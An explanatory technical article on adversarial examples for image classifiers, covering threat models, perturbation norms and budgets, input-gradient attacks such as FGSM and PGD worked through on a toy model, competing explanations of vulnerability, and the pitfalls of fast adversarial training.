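# Adversarial Examples from Loss Gradients: How Perturbations Are Computed, and How GAN-Based Generation Differs

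## What an adversarial example is, and which gradient produces it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. In the usual example, an image classifier labels a photograph correctly, but mislabels it as an ostrich after someone changes the pixel values by amounts a viewer would hardly notice. The change is called the perturbation, δ, so an original input x becomes x + δ.

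This work began with two papers from 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" and found such perturbations for image networks by numerical optimisation. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017), used gradients to get malicious PDF files past a detector.

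Besides security, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also gives worst-case testing as a reason to look for adversarial examples. A system that fails once in a billion cases will almost always pass a million random trials, which have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. A search that aims at failures can do much better.

### A classifier, its scores and its loss

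A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers (for an image, the pixel intensities, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1), and computes one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits, z. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It keeps their order, so it never changes the prediction.

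A loss measures the model's error on one input as a single number. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct label y. This loss is zero when p_y is 1 and grows without limit as p_y falls towards 0. A simpler measure is the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. If the margin is negative, the model has misclassified the input.

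This example uses a model small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs, x1 and x2, and three classes, A, B and C. The input is x = (0.6, 0.4), and the correct class is A.

| Class | Logit formula | Logit at x | e^z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 3x1 + x2 | 2.2 | 9.025 | 0.561 |
| B | x1 + 3x2 | 1.8 | 6.050 | 0.376 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.062 |

The model classifies this input correctly, with a margin of 0.4 and a loss of −log 0.561 = 0.577. Class A outscores class B wherever x1 > x2, so the boundary between them is the line x1 = x2, and the point (0.6, 0.4) is slightly on A's side.

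### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

The terms "slightly altered" and "wrong answer" are too vague to test without a threat model, which defines the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues consider a threat model part of any robustness claim, because without one the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace the picture with a different one.

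An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label t. If f(x) is the predicted label, the conditions are f(x + δ) ≠ y for an untargeted attack and f(x + δ) = t for a targeted one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the same conditions in slightly different symbols. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a ten-year retrospective on the field, calls the two goals "error-generic" and "error-specific" evasion. Some targets are much harder to reach than others, so a success rate for targeted attacks is hard to interpret without knowing how the experimenters chose t. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) therefore reports results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest one.

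Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs, which may be all the probabilities or only the top label. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) distinguishes up to four levels, with grey-box in the middle and "no-box" (no direct access at all) at the bottom. However, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that earlier papers used the same words for slightly different threat models, so it is worth checking what a given paper's attacker can see.

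Carlini and colleagues defend assuming a white-box attacker, even though few real attackers have the model's weights. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. The assumption also covers weaker attackers, because a model that withstands every attacker with full access also withstands those with less, while resisting only the weaker ones doesn't guarantee the same against full access.

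The last part of the threat model is how much the attacker may change, and for this most of the literature uses a norm, a measure of the size of a vector. Take the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04):

- The ℓ0 norm counts the altered coordinates, here 2.
- The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, here 0.07.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, here 0.05.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 0.04.

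The budget ε is the largest size allowed for δ, and what it permits depends on the norm used to measure that size. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by at most ε, while an ℓ0 budget lets the attacker change only a few pixels, but by any amount. x + δ must also remain a valid input, which for images means that every pixel stays between 0 and 1.

### The customary budgets

Most experiments use CIFAR-10, ImageNet or MNIST, and each has a conventional ℓ∞ budget. The budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour images in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixed these values for its public leaderboard of robust models, along with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the budget is usually 0.3, as in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial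 Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

The denominator 255 comes from how computers store images. Each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means eight of those steps, or about 3% of the full range. Mądry and colleagues write the same CIFAR-10 budget in raw units, as ε = 8. Mixing the two scales causes an error of a factor of 255.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave an early argument for the ℓ∞ norm. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. A budget of 8/255 exceeds this limit, so the argument does not justify it. Croce and colleagues rely on a weaker condition, that the budget be small enough for the true label to stay the same. MNIST can meet that condition with far larger changes because its pixels are nearly all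 "ink" or "no ink". Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 and report that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, from which no classifier can recover the label. Mądry and colleagues make this point against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a figure that can only mean the attack was weak.

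*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls the 8/255 budget unrealistically strong, because even simple detection algorithms catch almost all the altered images that RobustBench's standard attack produces. That is a fair reason not to treat a leaderboard score as a forecast of practical risk. It is a weaker objection to using 8/255 to define which perturbations are allowed, because the benchmark counts every wrong answer within that limit, whether or not a separate detector would have flagged the input.

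### What a norm misses about human perception

The more serious problem is that pixel norms track human perception poorly, although the budget is meant to keep the perturbation small to a human viewer. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that slightly rotating or shifting a photograph produces a large ℓp distance, even though the image looks the same to a person. Conversely, erasing a few important edges can change what people see while keeping the ℓp distance small. This is because the norm gives every pixel the same weight, even though some matter more to human perception. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that closeness in an ℓp norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

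*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses an MNIST example to show that, under the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, a digit can be closer to a digit of another class than to a noisy copy of itself. A perturbation budget large enough to allow the noisy copy would therefore also allow an image whose true label is different. This example favours ℓ∞, but Goodfellow adds that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better on other examples.

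*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) suggests that the field adopted pixel norms, despite their obvious faults, mostly by imitation. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms. A fifth of those assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

It is much less clear what should replace them. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) had people rate altered images, found ℓp norms unsuitable for measuring visible damage, and recommended objective image-quality metrics. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* also ran tests on people but argued against several of the alternatives, including structural similarity (a standard image-quality metric) and distances computed inside a neural network. Learned metrics such as LPIPS, which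 researchers developed to agree better with human judgement, are themselves trained models and can also be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible perturbations often reverse their ranking of which of two images is closer to a third.

Researchers still use ℓp norms, mainly because they are precise and easy to compute with. Carlini and colleagues concede that the ℓp threat model is "highly limited", but they argue that a model that fails against small ℓp perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, even though a model that resists them may fail too. Their argument seems right, and it means that findings of vulnerability in this literature deserve more trust than findings of robustness.

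### Two problems to solve

With a loss, a norm and a budget in hand, the search for an adversarial example becomes an optimisation problem, and there are two versions of it. One fixes the budget and does as much damage as possible:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ a valid input

The other insists on a wrong label and looks for the cheapest way to get it:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ a valid input

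In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to output a chosen label t. In the first problem, the attacker then lowers L(x + δ, t), the loss computed as if t were the correct label. In the second, the condition on the label becomes f(x + δ) = t.

The attacker wants to change the predicted label, but the fixed-budget problem maximises the loss because the loss changes smoothly and so has a gradient to follow. The label is constant almost everywhere and then jumps, so it gives no such gradient. However, a higher loss does not always mean a wrong label. With three classes, a loss below log 2 ≈ 0.693 means that the correct class has more than half the probability, so the model predicts it. A loss above log 3 ≈ 1.099 means that the correct class has less than a third, so the model predicts another class. Between these values, the prediction may be right or wrong.

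The fixed-budget problem measures a model by its robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues define as the fraction of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. An input that the model already gets wrong counts as a failure, because δ = 0 is always allowed. The smallest-change problem measures a model by the average or median distance to the nearest error. The smallest-change problem is more informative in one respect, because the exact smallest distance for each input would give the robust accuracy at every budget.

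Nobody can compute either quantity exactly for a large network. Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard for ℓp budgets even with a single-layer network, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. In practice, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack anyone has tried. This is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it. The top CIFAR-10 model on their leaderboard as of 2021 classified 92.23% of unaltered images correctly and 66.58% under the standard attack. Another evaluation had already lowered the second figure to 66.56%.

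### The gradient that does the work

The tool for both problems is a gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each of its variables changes. Training a neural network also runs on gradients of the loss, but the variables differ. In training, the input and its label stay fixed, the gradient is with respect to the model's weights θ, and each step moves the weights so that the loss falls. In an attack the weights stay fixed, the gradient is with respect to the input, and each step moves the input so that the loss rises. Mądry and colleagues put both in one formula, averaged over the data:

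minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples made against its current weights.

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in training, can also compute the input gradient. It starts at the loss and works back through the network one layer at a time, using the chain rule to multiply by each layer's derivative. Training uses the weight derivatives collected along the way, while an attacker carries the calculation through the first layer to get the derivative with respect to the input.

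Biggio and colleagues write this out for a small network with one hidden layer. Let h_k be the value of hidden unit k, v_ki the weight from input i to that unit, w_k the weight from that unit to the output, and s the output, with the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−u)) applied at both layers. Then

∂s/∂x_i = s(1 − s) Σ_k w_k h_k(1 − h_k) v_ki

The corresponding derivative for a first-layer weight, the one that training would use, is

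∂s/∂v_ki = s(1 − s) w_k h_k(1 − h_k) x_i

For each hidden unit, the chain rule gives the derivatives of the loss with respect to a weight and its input the same factors except the last. The last factor is the input in the weight's derivative and the weight in the input's derivative. The input's derivative also sums these products over all the hidden units that the input feeds.

For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the input gradient takes a form worth remembering. Substituting the softmax formula into L = −log p_y gives

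L = −z_y + log Σ_j e^(z_j)

Now differentiate with respect to x. The first term gives −∇z_y, where ∇z_y is the gradient of the correct class's logit. The derivative of the logarithm is Σ_i e^(z_i) ∇z_i divided by Σ_j e^(z_j), and each of those ratios is just a softmax probability. Hence

g = Σ_i p_i ∇z_i − ∇z_y

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the same expression with the terms for the correct class grouped. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the expression also equals the sum of p_i(∇z_i − ∇z_y) over the wrong classes. In this sum, each wrong class contributes the direction that raises its logit relative to the correct one, weighted by its probability.

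In the toy model the logits are linear, so their gradients are simply the coefficients: (3, 1) for A, (1, 3) for B and (0, 0) for C. Therefore

g = 0.561 × (3, 1) + 0.376 × (1, 3) + 0.062 × (0, 0) − (3, 1) = (−0.939, 0.690)

The first component is negative, so raising x1 lowers the loss and an attacker should reduce x1. The second is positive, so the attacker should increase x2. Both changes move the point closer to the line x1 = x2, beyond which the prediction becomes B. Each component's size is the rate at which the loss changes with that input. Raising x1 by 0.01 should therefore change the loss by about −0.0094, and recomputing the loss at (0.61, 0.4) gives a change of −0.0093.

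If only A and B existed, the gradient's two components would be equal and opposite. They differ in size because class C contributes 0.062 × (−3, −1). This term slightly favours reducing both inputs, because the logits of A and B fall towards C's constant zero as x1 and x2 shrink. An attacker who wanted the label C would replace y with C, which gives a gradient of (2.061, 1.690), and step in the opposite direction, lowering both x1 and x2.

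## One gradient step, and why it is enough to change the answer

The input gradient also predicts what a small perturbation will do to the loss. For a small δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ

where g·δ is the sum of g_i δ_i over all the inputs. The right-hand side is the linearised loss. An attacker who trusts it can swap the fixed-budget problem for a much easier one, which is to make g·δ as large as possible while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. This easier problem has an exact solution that needs only one gradient computation. The solution depends on the norm.

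### The best step under each norm

Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can maximise each term g_i δ_i separately. The term is largest when δ_i has the sign of g_i and the full size ε, and it then contributes ε|g_i|. Hence

δ = ε · sign(g), with a gain of ε Σ|g_i| = ε‖g‖1

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this step as the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It ignores the size of each gradient component, so a pixel that hardly affects the loss moves as far as the most influential one. Moving it that far does not increase the size of the perturbation under this norm.

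Under an ℓ2 budget the coordinates compete for a shared allowance. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and that it reaches this limit when they point the same way. The best step therefore follows the gradient itself:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖2, with a gain of ε‖g‖2

With an ℓ1 budget of ε, each unit of change to coordinate i raises the linearised loss by |g_i|. The attacker should therefore put the whole change on the coordinate with the largest |g_i|, which raises the loss by ε max|g_i|. If that pixel reaches 0 or 1 before the budget runs out, the attacker should apply the rest to the pixel with the next largest |g_i|.

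For a targeted attack with chosen label t, the sign flips:

δ = −ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tried two choices for the target class t, a wrong class picked at random and the class to which the model gives the lowest probability.

In the toy model, x = (0.6, 0.4) and g = (−0.939, 0.690), so FGSM lowers x1 by ε and raises x2 by ε. With ε = 0.1, the point moves to (0.5, 0.5) on the boundary, where A and B both have logits of 2.0. With ε = 0.15, it moves to (0.45, 0.55), where the logits are 1.9, 2.1 and 0, and the model predicts B.

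The linearised loss predicts a rise of 0.15 × (0.939 + 0.690) = 0.244 for the larger step. The true loss rises by 0.286, from 0.577 to 0.863. The approximation underestimates the rise because cross-entropy curves upwards when the logits are linear, so the curvature helps the attacker here.

The ℓ2 step reaches the same boundary at ε = 0.143, slightly more than the shortest possible distance of 0.141, because class C tilts the gradient slightly away from the perpendicular to the boundary. The ℓ1 step changes only x1 and needs ε = 0.2.

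A targeted step toward class C with ε = 0.15 moves the point to (0.45, 0.25) and raises C's probability from 0.062 to 0.108, but the model still predicts A. A larger ε would not help, because C's logit is always 0 and the other two are positive at every valid input except (0, 0), where all three tie.

### Why thousands of tiny changes add up

A change of 0.1 in each of two inputs is not subtle. Images have far more inputs, and this changes the arithmetic. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose that every gradient component has size 0.01, and take the customary budget of 8/255. FGSM then raises the linearised loss by

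3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

A rise of 0.96 in cross-entropy multiplies the correct label's probability by e^(−0.96), or about 0.38. A probability of 0.90 would drop to about 0.34.

Now change every pixel by the same 8/255, but choose each sign by tossing a coin. Half the changes help the attacker, half hurt, and they nearly cancel. The average effect on the linearised loss is zero, and its standard deviation is

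√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

An unlucky draw of that size lowers the probability from 0.90 to about 0.88. The noise and the FGSM perturbation have the same size under every norm used here and differ only in direction, but FGSM has about 55 times the effect. To match FGSM on a typical draw, the noise would have to change each pixel by about 1.7, which is more than the full pixel range of 0 to 1.

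Goodfellow and colleagues make the general argument for a single linear unit. If it has n weights with average magnitude m, the aligned perturbation changes its output by εmn. The effect on the output therefore grows in proportion to n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

### What the first experiments found

Goodfellow and colleagues then applied FGSM to softmax and logistic regression, which are linear classifiers, and to maxout and radial basis function (RBF) networks. A maxout network is a deep network whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions. An RBF network is far from linear because it responds strongly only to inputs near a learned centre.

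| Model | Data | ε | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled data, so it is not comparable with 8/255. Logistic regression had an error rate of only 1.6% on unaltered digits. For that model, FGSM finds the exact perturbation that increases the loss most within the budget, because the loss depends on the input only through one weighted sum, and the step that moves this sum furthest in the wrong direction also increases the loss most.

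"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also trained a maxout network on an equal mixture of ordinary digits and FGSM examples, which were recomputed as the weights changed. Its error on FGSM examples was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the ordinary network. The paper trained two more networks with random noise to test whether any perturbation of that size would work as well. Error on FGSM examples was 86.2% for the network trained with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and 90.4% for the one trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.

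Kurakin and colleagues also found that training on random noise did not make Inception v3, a large image classifier, more resistant to FGSM on ImageNet. When FGSM could change each pixel value by up to 16/255, the model's accuracy was 36.7% after ordinary training, 32.7% after training on random-sign noise, and 72.2% after training on one-step adversarial examples aimed at the least likely class. Random noise of this size almost never points close to the harmful direction, so a network trained on it sees few examples that resemble an attack.

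### Does linearity explain the vulnerability?

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. As ε grew and the input moved further in one direction, the maxout network's logits changed along nearly straight segments, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that extreme non-linearity leaves tiny pockets of misclassified points scattered through the input space. If that were the cause, the errors should have been brief, coming and going as ε grew.

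Linearity may also explain transfer, in which an adversarial example made on one model fools another. If different networks approximate the same linear classifier, a perturbation in the same direction should cause errors in all of them. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%.

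This is good evidence that linear behaviour makes adversarial examples easy to find. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, deny that linear behaviour explains why adversarial examples exist. They point out that the change a perturbation causes in a linear unit's output grows with the number of inputs, but so does the output itself, so the ratio between them need not change.

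They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. Its error in telling 3s from 7s was 2.7% at both sizes. Making it misclassify 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives typical changes of 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, which are nearly the same even though the large images have about fifty times as many pixels.

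The experiment shows that high dimension alone does not make a model fragile. It does not show what happens when extra inputs carry new information, because enlarging a digit mostly repeats the evidence already in it. The objection does not affect the comparison with noise, since an aligned step still has √n times the typical effect of a random one. But that comparison does not show how large the aligned effect is relative to the margin it must overcome.

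Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The left half of every image was noise, and the right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The SVM learned to ignore the left half. Following its gradient turned the black half grey and then white, so the image itself had changed class by the time the classifier changed its answer.

### Boundaries that tilt towards the data

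Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise because the decision boundary lies too close to the data, rather than because of linearity. Real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary can cross this sheet in the right place, and so classify well, while being tilted almost parallel to the sheet. Every image is then a short distance from the boundary, in a direction in which real images hardly vary.

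The tilt is the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the averages of the two classes. Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data vary little barely reduces accuracy. In one example, the variance of the data is a million times smaller along the tilting direction than across it, and increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the data. If the tilting direction is perpendicular to the line between the class averages, the same increase also reduces the boundary's distance from them to about a sixth of what it was.

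Tanay and Griffin attribute the strongest tilts to overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training data. They varied the regularisation of an SVM on MNIST, the penalty that discourages overfitting. The tilt was about 5% of a right angle under the heaviest penalty and about 92% under the lightest, with test errors lowest somewhere in between. The weakly regularised models were vulnerable to faint, noise-like perturbations similar to those that fool deep networks.

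If the same process operates in deep networks, suitable regularisation should remove their worst adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin say they do not know how to do this. Even for the SVM, an ordinary ℓ2 penalty stopped working once they rescaled the pixels. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) makes a related conjecture, that adversarial training removes the tilt and so keeps loss gradients closer to the directions in which natural images vary.

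### Features that predict the label but break easily

A third explanation is that the sensitive directions are useful to the model. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each input. Useful features that fail this test are non-robust. Ordinary training favours any feature that predicts the label, so a model can learn non-robust features as well as robust ones.

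If this account is right, the perturbations themselves should contain information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by perturbing each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard model assigned it a chosen class t, then labelling the image t. A picture that plainly shows a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". They trained a new model from scratch on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

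The new model scored 63.3% when t was random, against 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. A weakness of this version is that the perturbation may leak a little robust information about t into the image, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Gabriel Goh that measured a small leak. In a second version, they chose t by a fixed rule, so that all images of one class received the same wrong label. The visible content was then consistently paired with the wrong label, so a model that relied on it would fail on ordinary images. The new model still scored 43.7%, which a leak of robust features cannot easily explain.

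They also tried removing the fragile features. Starting from an unrelated image, they adjusted the pixels until an adversarially trained model represented it internally the same way as a given training image. A classifier given only ordinary training on these reconstructed images was accurate and substantially robust. When they repeated the procedure with a standard model's representations, the classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. So the training data can greatly affect robustness even when the training method stays the same.

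The relabelling result is hard to explain if overfitting is the main cause. If the perturbations exploited only accidents of one model's training, a second model could not have learned from them to classify new images. The result fits better with the milder cases in Tanay and Griffin's own scheme, in which tilting the boundary makes the classifier more accurate.

Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples work this way. They mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer between models and cannot be used to train a new model to classify well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights.

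### Interference between features

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) look for the cause inside the network. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions are not all at right angles. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also changes the readings of others.

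A small example shows how an attack can use this. Suppose a network has four inputs, each giving the evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. The network compresses the inputs into two dimensions by giving classes 1 and 3 opposite directions, and likewise classes 2 and 4. Class 1's logit is then its own evidence minus class 3's, and class 2's is its own minus class 4's.

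The network correctly assigns evidence of (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0) to class 1. An ℓ∞ step of 0.04 that keeps the evidence from going below zero changes it to (0.56, 0.54, 0.04, 0). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but its logit is now 0.52 and class 2's is 0.54, so the irrelevant evidence for class 3 has changed the prediction. With four dimensions, the network could keep the classes separate, and the prediction would change only when the true class did.

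Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on a task of this kind. Without compression, none of their 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example. With compression, projected gradient descent (PGD, a multi-step attack) found perturbations that pointed in nearly the same direction as the ones they had calculated from the feature directions, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is an exact match. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network is linear. The calculated direction is therefore the gradient of the difference between two logits, which a gradient attack ought to find.

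The transfer experiment is more informative. When networks were trained on inputs with no correlations, each random initialization led to a different arrangement of features, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. Strong correlations in the inputs led to nearly the same arrangement each time, and 98% of attacks transferred.

The evidence from image classifiers is correlational. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer and tested whether overlaps between its class directions predicted how an attack would disturb classes other than its source and target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so interference between class directions in the final layer cannot be the whole cause of vulnerability. They claim that superposition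 is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

Their account differs from that of Ilyas and colleagues on whether fragility comes from the data or from how the network encodes them. Each side has changed one factor and held the other roughly fixed. Altering the images changed the robustness of models trained in the ordinary way, and fitting more classes into the same number of dimensions lowered robustness on the synthetic task. Both factors therefore matter, but nobody has yet measured how much each contributes in a large image model. Local linearity explains why a single gradient is often enough to find the weakness, and it has the best support of these explanations on that narrower question.

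### Where a single step falls short

The linear approximation gets worse as the step gets longer. Including the next term gives

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes from place to place. When the last term is large and negative, a full step in the gradient's direction can overshoot the region of high loss.

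On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues report that FGSM causes an error rate of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, so a sixteenfold increase in budget raises the error only slightly. Their one-step attack towards the least likely class became weaker at the top of its range, with the standard model's accuracy on the altered images rising from 27.2% at 8/255 to 29.5% at 16/255. Taking many small steps towards that class, with a new gradient at each step, fooled the network in more than 99% of cases.

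A stranger failure is that a model trained on FGSM examples can classify FGSM-perturbed images more accurately than unaltered ones. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 this way, and it classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly but between 86.2% and 88.7% of the attacked ones. They call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and a single step changes the image so predictably that the network can learn to infer the label from the change.

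"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" reports that when a model was trained and tested with steps towards the least likely class, which do not use the true label, its accuracy fell as expected, from 77.3% on unaltered images to about 73% on attacked ones. The paper therefore recommends replacing the true label with the model's own prediction when computing a one-step attack.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this explanation because the same effect appeared when the attack used no true labels. It reports that, for some small budgets, moving in the one-step direction lowered the loss of a model trained on one-step examples. In that case the gradient points the wrong way, which explains the effect without a hidden code. On either explanation, an attack is defective if accuracy is higher under it than without it, because leaving the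 images unchanged would have served the attacker better.

### Why training on one-step examples can collapse

One-step examples take little compute to generate, which makes them attractive for adversarial training. But training on them gave Kurakin and colleagues' model almost no protection against a multi-step attack. The model was trained on steps towards the least likely class, and it classified 73.9% of images correctly under the same one-step attack at 16/255. Under the multi-step version it classified 1.5% correctly, compared with 0.7% for a model with no adversarial training.

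In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explain how this can happen. Training lowers the loss on the examples that the one-step attack produces. A model can achieve this by becoming robust, so that no allowed perturbation raises the loss much, or by bending its loss surface near each training image, so that the gradient no longer leads to the harmful perturbations. Both can produce the same low training loss, but only robustness protects against a better attack.

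They found signs of bending in the same Inception model's loss surface. The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 for the standard model and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The gradient's average size had risen from 0.10 to 0.17, but the gradient had become a poor guide to the wider surface. One-step examples computed on the adversarially trained model itself caused an error rate of 26.6%, while those computed on a different, undefended model caused up to 36.3%. It is a typical symptom of gradient masking when an attack works better with another model's gradient than with the model's own.

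Tramèr and colleagues countered the problem with a new attack and a new defense. The attack takes a small random step first, then computes the gradient from there, outside the region where the gradient is distorted. The defense adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed models to the training data, and the model in training cannot weaken those examples by distorting its own gradient. This improved robustness to transferred attacks, which is easier to achieve than robustness to an attacker with full access to the model.

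Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, moved the random step into training. For each image they drew δ at random from the allowed range, took one signed gradient step of size α, and clipped the result back to that range. They trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and tested every model with a strong 50-step attack with ten random restarts.

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under multi-step attack | Minutes of training |
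|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero, α = 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.37 |
| FGSM from zero, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.89 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.33 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.17 |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.06 |
| Seven-step PGD, same speed-ups | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Adding the random start took the model from no robustness to a good deal of it, with almost no extra computation. Wong and colleagues describe the result as equal to multi-step training, which somewhat overstates it. The result matches the 45.80% that Mądry and colleagues reported under a weaker attack, but it is more than four points behind in the like-for-like comparison. It is still remarkable for less than a fifth of the training time.

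They called the failure in the 0.00% rows "catastrophic overfitting" and suggested that those models had adapted to too narrow a set of perturbations. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes the random start's success to the final perturbation being shorter on average, since the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances.

With α = ε, a random start shortens the perturbation. After the step and clipping, each pixel has changed by 0.75ε on average, compared with exactly ε for plain FGSM. With α = 2ε, the step always takes the pixel to the limit, wherever it started. Wong and colleagues' model lost its robustness at this setting despite the random start, so the results in their table support the explanation that random starts help by shortening perturbations more than the explanation that they help by varying them.

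If length is the problem, a random start should also fail at larger budgets. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports that at ε = 16/255, training with a random start gave 22.24% accuracy under a multi-step attack, compared with 30.65% for training with ten-step PGD. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start also failed with longer training. It postponed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to about the 70th, but did not prevent it.

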